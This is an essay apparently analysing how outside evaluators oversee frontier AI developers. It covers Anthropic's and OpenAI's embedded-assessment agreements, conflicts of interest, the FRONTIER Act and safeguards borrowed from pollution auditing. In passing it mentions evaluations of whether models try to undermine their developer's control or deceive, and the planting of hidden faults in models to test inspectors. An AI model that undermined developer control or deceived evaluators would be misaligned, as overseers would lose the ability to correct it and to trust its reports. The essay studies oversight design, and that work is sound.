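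Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outside evaluators because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of that material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can read it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

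METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

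Readers therefore got the conclusions without most of the evidence, as they would from a certificate. A certifier could announce a result despite a developer's need for secrecy, but almost no one else could check it, so buyers would have to judge the certifier by its record. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a simple pass would hide that uncertainty.

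METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the size and framing of a survey about how people used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This suggests that METR is willing to embarrass a company it needs access from, though the evidence would be stronger if METR had also rejected the conclusion.

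Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

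Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place in banks. Gyges is right that the two differ in authority, since a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't remove its supervisor. A certifier could manage with less power than a bank supervisor because it would only have to withhold its mark. But it would still need access to inspect a model, and a developer that ended that access would lose only a voluntary mark.

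### What OpenAI agreed to

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
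| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Model internals, mainly during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

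OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a subject, and the assessor has some freedom within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce can review selected tests, past transcripts and the raw reasoning of a few models. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

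Transluce takes no money for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

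Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board committee will see its complete findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. So Transluce's public report will omit the models that may matter most for those risks. This restriction would matter less for a certificate meant for customers, who use only released models.

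Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but customers may keep relying on the model in the meantime. A certifier could suspend the certificate immediately and publish the details later.

OpenAI's November protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off rules generally require people to wait before moving between an inspector and a company it inspects. These rules matter because the field is so small. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and at OpenAI he was METR's technical contact for an investigation. A long cooling-off period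 would make assessors more independent but could keep some of the few qualified people out of the work.

### How far the pilots fall short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo said before the pilot that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, has since complained that OpenAI treats the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

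Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values those conversations because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

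OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Employees may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. In early October the press reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three deny wrongdoing and say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says they committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute may make employees less willing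 to volunteer information to an assessor.

The terms are still better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. Its 2025 contract excerpts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can now state publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its work, and calls this an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks the programme clearly breaks Altman's promise.

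### The company hired to look inside

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is closest to the kind of inspector a certificate of internal inspection would need. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse models' internals. But according to OpenAI's announcement, their main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

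Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work could still do more for safety than a certificate would. If Goodfire finds a fault during training, OpenAI may be able to fix it before any customer uses the model. But a company that helped debug a model would be a poor choice to certify it later, because it would be judging its own repairs.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

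Even the possibility of a sale could matter more to a certifier than an inspection fee. Suppose a certifier earns $1 million for an inspection and thinks that pleasing the developer raises the chance that the developer will buy it for $5 billion by one percentage point. That extra chance is worth $50 million to the certifier's owners, or 50 times the fee. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners were not eager to sell to OpenAI, but buyers of a certified model could not know whether those owners would sell at a higher price.

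Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire. An inspector with this background might be too harsh on OpenAI or too lenient on Anthropic, and even an accurate report could look biased. Anthropic's independence rule says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they inspect, but a certifier would also need a rule against accepting investment from developers.

The offer shows that a developer may value interpretability without any certificate. OpenAI had an expensive problem and considered spending billions on a company that might help explain it. Developers therefore already have a reason to look for faults that hurt them. But the talks came after serious breaches, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would pay to find a fault that harmed only outsiders or that nobody had noticed.

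### Private regulators under a government licence

A law could require developers to accept inspectors they would not have invited. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

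Suppose the government requires that a model give usable help with a cyberattack in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. One private regulator might require filters around the model, while another might examine its activations. If both met the target, developers would choose the regulator that cost them less. Internal inspection would therefore spread only if it achieved the required safety more cheaply or more reliably than other methods. The IVO schemes that Fathom supports work in much the same way.

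Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that competition would encourage regulators to invent better methods. They intend the threat of losing a licence to stop regulators from being lenient to win clients.

As with IVOs, the threat works only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing. The government could send a model thousands of prompts to measure how often it helps with attacks, but it has no comparable way to count rare hidden faults. A regulatory market would therefore probably work best for harms that output tests can already measure, where internal inspection is least needed.

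The small number of clients is also a problem. If five frontier developers choose among three private regulators, each regulator has fewer than two clients on average. A regulator paid equally by two clients would lose half its income if either left. A New York garage that fails a car risks losing only one of many customers, yet competition still made garages more lenient.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

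The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) and give it access, whereas the programmes in California and Connecticut are voluntary. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Every six months, the IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This improves on letting the developer see the report first and ask for changes. An IVO would still want to correct honest mistakes, but the government would have seen the original version.

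The bill would protect verifiers from liability unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without that protection, a small organisation might refuse the work, since a single missed fault could lead to claims far larger than its assets. But the protection also covers carelessness. A verifier that skipped a difficult test and missed a fault might lose clients or its licence, but it wouldn't have to compensate the victims. Under Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance, insurers would have to pay for the same mistake.

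The government would also review verifiers' independence every year. These reviews could reveal that a developer had invested in a verifier, or that a verifier earned most of its income from one client. They would be less likely to reveal that an independent verifier was bad at its job.

The bill does not require interpretability, so an IVO could rely on output tests, documents and interviews, which might be a better use of its time for many risks. Even if the IVO did examine activations, a report that only the government and the developer could read would not help a buyer choose between two models, so it could not create a price premium. The developer's incentive would then have to come from what the government did with the report.

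### Which safeguards suit a handful of inspectors

The reforms in Gujarat made pollution auditors far less likely to file false reports. They changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The new arrangements for AI have adopted little of this.

| Safeguard in Gujarat | Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the inspector at random | The company and the assessor choose each other | The developer hires a licensed verifier |
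| A central pool pays a fixed fee | No pool; Transluce works unpaid | The developer hires the verifier directly |
| A second team repeats some of the measurements | OpenAI's assessors mostly study different subjects | Yearly review of verifiers' independence |
| Accurate inspectors earn more | No announced bonus for accuracy | Immunity for honest mistakes |

Random assignment can help even when there are few inspectors. An inspector with four equally valuable clients, each able to dismiss it, risks a quarter of its business by writing a harsh report. If a third party assigned the work at random, a harsh report wouldn't affect the inspector's chance of getting the next job. That would be true even with only two inspectors, although each developer would soon get to know both.

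Finding enough eligible inspectors is harder. Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors hired mainly to examine model internals. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would bar it from inspecting Anthropic, which has invested in it, and OpenAI, which is its client and Anthropic's rival, so there could be nobody left to assign. OpenAI's right to approve individual assessors would also weaken random assignment, because a developer could reject the people it feared most. A government could carry out the security checks instead.

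There also aren't enough inspectors. If a thorough inspection takes six people four months, the size of Apollo's pilot, then METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, 12 people in total, could complete six a year. At that rate, if five developers each released six models a year, inspecting them all would take about 60 people. Apollo also expects its team to cover only part of what it thinks a credible assessment requires.

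A shortage of inspectors could make them stricter if inspection were compulsory. A developer that dismissed its inspector might find every other qualified one busy, so its threat to switch inspectors would be weak. Under a voluntary scheme, however, the developer could release the model without an inspection.

Pooled pay doesn't require many inspectors or clients. Five developers that each contributed $4 million a year could fund ten inspections at $2 million each. They would have to commit the money for several years, since a developer that could withdraw after a bad report would still have power over the inspectors. But AI inspectors also depend on developers for access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI but still needs its permission to examine each model. METR gets access to models, and tokens to use them, from the companies it works with. Pooled pay would work much better if developers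 also had to guarantee access in advance, by law or by a contract they couldn't end early.

Re-inspection is probably the easiest safeguard to introduce now, because it needs only a second competent team. A saved copy of a model's weights stays the same between inspections, unlike a factory's pollution, which may change. If a second team runs the same test on the same copy with the same settings and gets a very different result, somebody probably made a mistake or misreported the result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

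With so few models, however, checking a small sample of inspections may not be enough. Suppose inspectors complete 20 inspections a year and each has a one in ten chance of containing a serious error. If re-inspection always catches such errors, repeating four of the inspections has about a 34% chance of finding at least one, and repeating all 20 raises the chance to 88%. Repeating them all would be expensive, so it might make more sense to repeat a random fifth of the measurements within every inspection, so that a careless inspector could not count on any inspection going unchecked.

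Testing inspectors on models with planted faults would also work if there were only a few inspectors, but such a test is harder to disguise from an embedded assessor. METR's team at OpenAI can look at versions of a model saved at different stages of training, so it might notice that a test model had an unusual history. An overseer could ask the developer to help create a convincing fake, but then the developer would know about the test and might warn its inspector. Testing inspectors openly before licensing them would be easier, although they might take more care over a known test than over routine work.

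Paying inspectors for accuracy would be difficult at first. The Gujarat researchers had many auditors to rank, but a ranking of two or three AI inspectors would depend heavily on luck. If each searched 20 models with planted faults and one found 14 faults while another found 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. A pool could instead pay a bonus for each planted fault an inspector found and deduct an amount for each false alarm, so inspectors wouldn't have to outperform each other to earn it.
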